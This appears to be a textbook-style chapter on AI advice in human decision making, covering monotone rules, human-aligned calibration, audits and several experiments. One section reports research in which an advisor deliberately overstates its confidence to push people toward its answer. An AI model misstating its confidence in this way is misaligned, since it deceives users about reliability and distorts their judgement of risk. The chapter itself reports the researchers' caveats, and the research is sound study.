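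The best rule is to act when exactly one of the two is high, which gains (0.3 + 0.4)/4 = 0.175 per case. But under a monotone rule, a person who acts when one is high must also act when both are. The best monotone rule is to act unless both are low, which gains (−0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4)/4 = 0.125. Following only the advisor gains 0.05, and following only one's own confidence gains 0.025.

Numbers like these could arise if a disease usually causes either a suspicious scan or suspicious symptoms, while a harmless condition often causes both. The advisor may be as good as its inputs allow. If it sees only a scan with two possible results, 0.6 and 0.4 are the true probabilities given that scan. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that the problem can occur even with such an advisor, because the person has information that the advisor lacks.

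They call a person who follows a monotone rule rational, which is generous, since anyone who knew the four frequencies would do better by breaking the rule. The claim is more convincing if it means that people are unlikely to discover the better rule, because few would think of acting on either sign alone but not on both together. The theorem shows only that such situations exist, not that they are common.

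Two calibrated sources can do worse together than either does alone. In the example, someone who predicts the event only when both values are high is right 40% of the time, compared with 55% for the person alone and 60% for the advisor alone. More generally, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no prediction will sometimes be less accurate than the least accurate source, unless it essentially always defers to the same source. Their result suggests one arrangement with a guarantee, in which one party corrects only the other's obvious errors.

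### Human-alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a condition that makes monotone rules safe. An advisor is perfectly aligned with a person if

P(y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

So the event never becomes less frequent when one value rises and the other rises or stays the same. For approximate alignment with tolerance α, an auditor may set aside a fraction α/2 of the cases at each level of the person's confidence. Among the remaining cases, no drop in frequency may exceed α.

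Write u(a, y) for the payoff from action a when the outcome is y, with a = 1 for acting. If the advisor is aligned to within α, some monotone rule has an average payoff that falls short of the best rule's by at most

α · [u(1, 1) − u(0, 1) + 1.5 · (u(0, 0) − u(1, 0))]

With the payoffs in the example, the bound is 1.25α. The largest drop in the example is from 0.9 to 0.3. At α = 0.6 the bound is 0.75, although the actual shortfall is only 0.05. The bound is therefore useful only when α is small. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01, α would have to be at most 0.008.

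The theorem promises that a good monotone rule exists, but a person still has to find it.

Alignment does not guarantee that the stated numbers are right. An advisor that replaced 0.6 with 0.99 and 0.4 with 0.01 would be as aligned as before. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore define human-aligned calibration, which requires both alignment and calibration.

### Calibration at each level of the person's confidence

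One way to get both is multicalibration, with the person's confidence levels as the groups. Suppose that at every confidence level, the true frequency is within α/2 of each stated probability. Compare a pair (h, b) of confidence and stated probability with a pair (h′, b′) in which neither value is lower. The frequency is at most b + α/2 for the first pair and at least b′ − α/2 for the second. Since b′ ≥ b, the frequency can drop by at most α from the first pair to the second, as alignment requires.

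In the example, the advisor would first have to learn how confident the person is. It would then state a probability of 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 or 0, and a person who acted whenever that probability was above 0.5 would gain the full 0.175. The person's own confidence would add nothing, because the stated probability would already reflect it.

Alignment alone is a weaker requirement than multicalibration. Suppose the true frequency of an outcome is 0.9 when the advisor's and the person's confidence are both high, 0.6 when only the advisor's is high, 0.4 when only the person's is high, and 0.1 when both are low. An advisor that states 0.75 when its confidence is high and 0.25 when it is low is calibrated and perfectly aligned without knowing the person's confidence. It isn't multicalibrated, so the person's confidence still matters. For instance, a person who should act only when the probability is above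 0.65 should act only when both are highly confident.

### What an auditor has to collect

To verify alignment, an auditor needs to know, for each case, the person's confidence before seeing the advice, the advisor's probability, and the outcome. An operator's logs may well lack the person's initial confidence, and it can't be reliably collected afterwards because the advice may already have changed the person's mind. The interface therefore has to collect the person's estimate before it shows the advice.

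The auditor then sorts the cases by both values and looks for drops in frequency. If each value has two levels, as in the example, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 254 labels per combination, or about 1,000 in all, are enough to estimate every frequency to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. With four levels of the person's confidence and ten stated probabilities, the same bound gives 369 labels for each of 40 combinations, or 14,760 in all. Both totals assume that the combinations are equally common.

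A repair works the same way as the audit. Because the levels of confidence don't overlap, the provider can run histogram binning separately within each. By Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's derivation, about 48,000 labels are sufficient, ignoring constants, for four equally common levels with five bins each, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence.

People may also report their confidence inaccurately. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) warn in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that this can affect both the check and the repair. A certificate applies only to people whose confidence behaves like that of the people sampled, so a hospital that hires inexperienced staff should repeat the audit.

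### Evidence from four tasks

In their 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the United States. Participants judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They stated their confidence before and after seeing advice. The "AI" advice was an average of other people's answers.

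In all four tasks, the higher the advisor's probability, the further people's confidence shifted toward "yes", which supports the assumption of monotone rules. Alignment was best in the cities task, with a single violation, and worst in the incomes task, where the largest drop in frequency was 0.298.

The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen "no" case. Advice improved people's performance in every task, but people with advice beat the advisor alone only in the cities task, which was the best aligned.

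This fits the theory, but the sizes of the gaps do not match the degree of alignment. For paintings, where the largest drop was only 0.058, people with advice scored 82.0% and the advisor alone 86.7%. For incomes, the worst-aligned task, the scores were almost equal, at 79.9% and 80.0%. The four tasks also differ in many other ways, so they can't isolate the effect of alignment, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call for caution until an experiment varies alignment within one task.

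### A card game with adjustable alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ran an experiment with 703 people, described in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (2025). In each of 24 rounds, the game drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card and stated their confidence. They then saw the advisor's probability that the card was red and could revise both their guess and their confidence. Each correct final guess earned a point worth £0.12, and each wrong one lost a point.

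The advisor was calibrated by design. It stated each probability for two equally common kinds of pile, one with more red cards than stated and one with fewer. The researchers varied alignment by changing how the 21 cards were chosen. One group saw a fair sample. A second saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of pile. A third saw a sample that favoured black cards from the redder pile and red cards from the blacker one, so people tended to be more confident of red when red was less likely.

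A fourth group saw cards chosen in the same way as the third group's, but had a repaired advisor. The researchers had fitted the repair to games played by another 302 people, using five bins at each of four levels of confidence.

| Cards shown | Largest drop in frequency | ECE of the advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Differences exaggerated | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Differences reversed | 0.20 | 0.036 |
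| Differences reversed, advisor repaired | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The main measure was how often the final guess was right, meaning that it matched the majority colour of the pile. When people's first guess was wrong, their final guess was right more often in the two well-aligned groups than in the third, by at least 15 percentage points. When the first guess was right, the well-aligned groups did worse by one or two points, because the advice sometimes misled them. Better calibration does not explain the advantage, since the third group's advisor had a lower ECE than the other two advisors.

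But the first three groups also saw different cards, so they differed in more than alignment. The comparison between the third and fourth groups is cleaner, because only the advisor's probabilities changed. There the improvement was about two percentage points whether the first guess had been right or wrong, though the evidence was strong for right first guesses and weak for wrong ones. The researchers also fitted the repair to the known share of red cards in each pile instead of to individual outcomes, an advantage that real applications lack.

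The theorem may not explain the results either. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated the best accuracy that any monotone rule could have reached in each group, and found that it barely differed between groups. People's actual accuracy differed more. Alignment may therefore help more by making a good rule easier to find than by raising the best accuracy people can reach.

### Learning when to trust the advice

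The 2026 paper by Corvelo Benz and colleagues addresses that possibility. It considers someone who makes T decisions in a row and learns the outcome after each. Without alignment, the person has to learn separately what to do for every combination of the two values. If there are H levels of the person's confidence and B stated probabilities, then for any way of learning there is a situation in which the total regret is at least of the order of

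√(H · B · T)

With perfect alignment, the best rule at each level of the person's confidence is a cutoff on the advisor's probability. The paper gives a method that learns these cutoffs with a total regret of at most the order of

√(H · T · log T)

The number of stated probabilities no longer matters. With four levels of confidence, 100 stated probabilities and 10,000 decisions, the two expressions are 2,000 and about 607, ignoring constants.

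The researchers then replayed the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks in random order. Their method had less regret than one that learned every combination separately, in every card-game group and every task except incomes. The data were not perfectly aligned, but the method needs only that the event becomes more frequent as the advisor's probability rises, at each level of the person's confidence. The incomes data mostly did not meet this condition.

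This evidence concerns how hard the problem is for an algorithm, since no person learned anything in the replay. The theory also assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the person decides. That isn't always true. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the customer would have repaid it.

### Advice that overstates its confidence

If people underuse good advice, an advisor might help them by exaggerating its confidence. Suppose a person switches to the opposite answer only if the advisor's stated confidence exceeds their own by more than 10 percentage points. The person is 70% confident in one answer, the advisor states 75% confidence in the opposite answer, and the advisor is right in 75% of such disagreements. The person keeps their answer and is right 25% of the time. If the advisor stated 85% instead, the person would switch and be right 75% of the time.

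Vodrahalli and colleagues tested this idea on the same kinds of task. They trained a model to predict how people respond to advice, then used it to find an adjustment that raised the advice's stated confidence without changing the recommended answer. The adjustment set a minimum confidence even for the least certain answers. In a new experiment with 50 people per task, half saw the original advice, which had an ECE of 0.074, and half saw the exaggerated version.

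Exaggeration improved final accuracy in nearly all tasks. In a further test with 50 people per task in the United Kingdom, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

The method worked where the advice was more accurate than the person's own judgement. For paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, while people on their own were right 64% of the time. Exaggeration helped less in the two tasks where the advice was less accurate, and it could do harm where the person is the better judge. Vodrahalli and colleagues tested no experts and did not study how people adapt over time. They acknowledge that the exaggerated numbers can mislead users and that the method is not suitable for practical use.

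Exaggerated confidence also leads anyone who takes the number literally to misjudge their expected loss. Suppose an answer that is right 60% of the time is given with 85% confidence. A user who can abstain at a loss of 0.25 will answer, expecting a loss of 0.15, but will lose 0.40 on average. A provider that serves both people and programs would therefore need to keep the calibrated probability available.

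### Teaching people to judge probabilities

A different kind of miscalibration can help people after they stop receiving advice. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a preregistered study from November 2026, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They judged 100 images with feedback on the true answer, then 100 with an AI's prediction shown after each estimate, and then 180 with neither.

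All participants saw predictions from the same image classifier, which was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate model. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than four fifths of the images. A third group saw only the predicted class.

Only the group with the cautious, miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error, the average squared gap between stated probability and true frequency, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, so the typical gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20. By the researchers' fitted curve, ignoring a small overall bias, a stated 90% corresponded to a true frequency of about 65% before and 77% after. The other two groups' calibration errors hardly changed.

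The participants had not learned to tell hard images from easy ones. Accuracy rose by three or four points in every group, with no clear difference between groups. The first group seems to have picked up a general habit of caution from the display. That caution helped because novices start out too certain, and a well-calibrated display from a very accurate model gives them no example of doubt.

Advice should therefore be tested by how well people decide while they can see it, and teaching by how well they judge without it. Overstated confidence helped people decide with the advice in view, while understated confidence helped them learn to judge alone. An exaggerated display might improve today's decisions but make people more overconfident later, since the 2026 study cites evidence that people's confidence drifts toward that of an AI they work with. The study recommends keeping the calibrated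 probability available and disclosing any version altered for teaching.

The teaching experiment covered one task in a single session, so it does not show whether the habit lasts or carries over to other judgements.

### Beyond card games and binary tasks

None of these experiments tested trained professionals making decisions in their own field. A card player's information consists of 21 visible cards, while a doctor's comes from years of practice and is hard to express as one number. Mistakes in the game cost pennies, and participants saw the drawn card at once.

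Advice often comes with reasons as well as a number. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI systems, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations raised people's confidence but made them no more accurate than the prediction alone did. An alignment audit that records only two numbers cannot detect these effects.

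The theory covers only two outcomes and two actions. With more outcomes, a "higher" forecast has no obvious meaning. The hypothetical medical advisor's forecasts (.5, .3, .2) and (.3, .2, .5), for example, have no natural order. For the drug, one could rank them by the computed gain from treatment (0.2 for the first, 0.1 for the second) and ask the doctor to estimate the same gain. Another treatment could reverse the ranking, so an advisor aligned with the doctor for one decision might be misaligned for the next.
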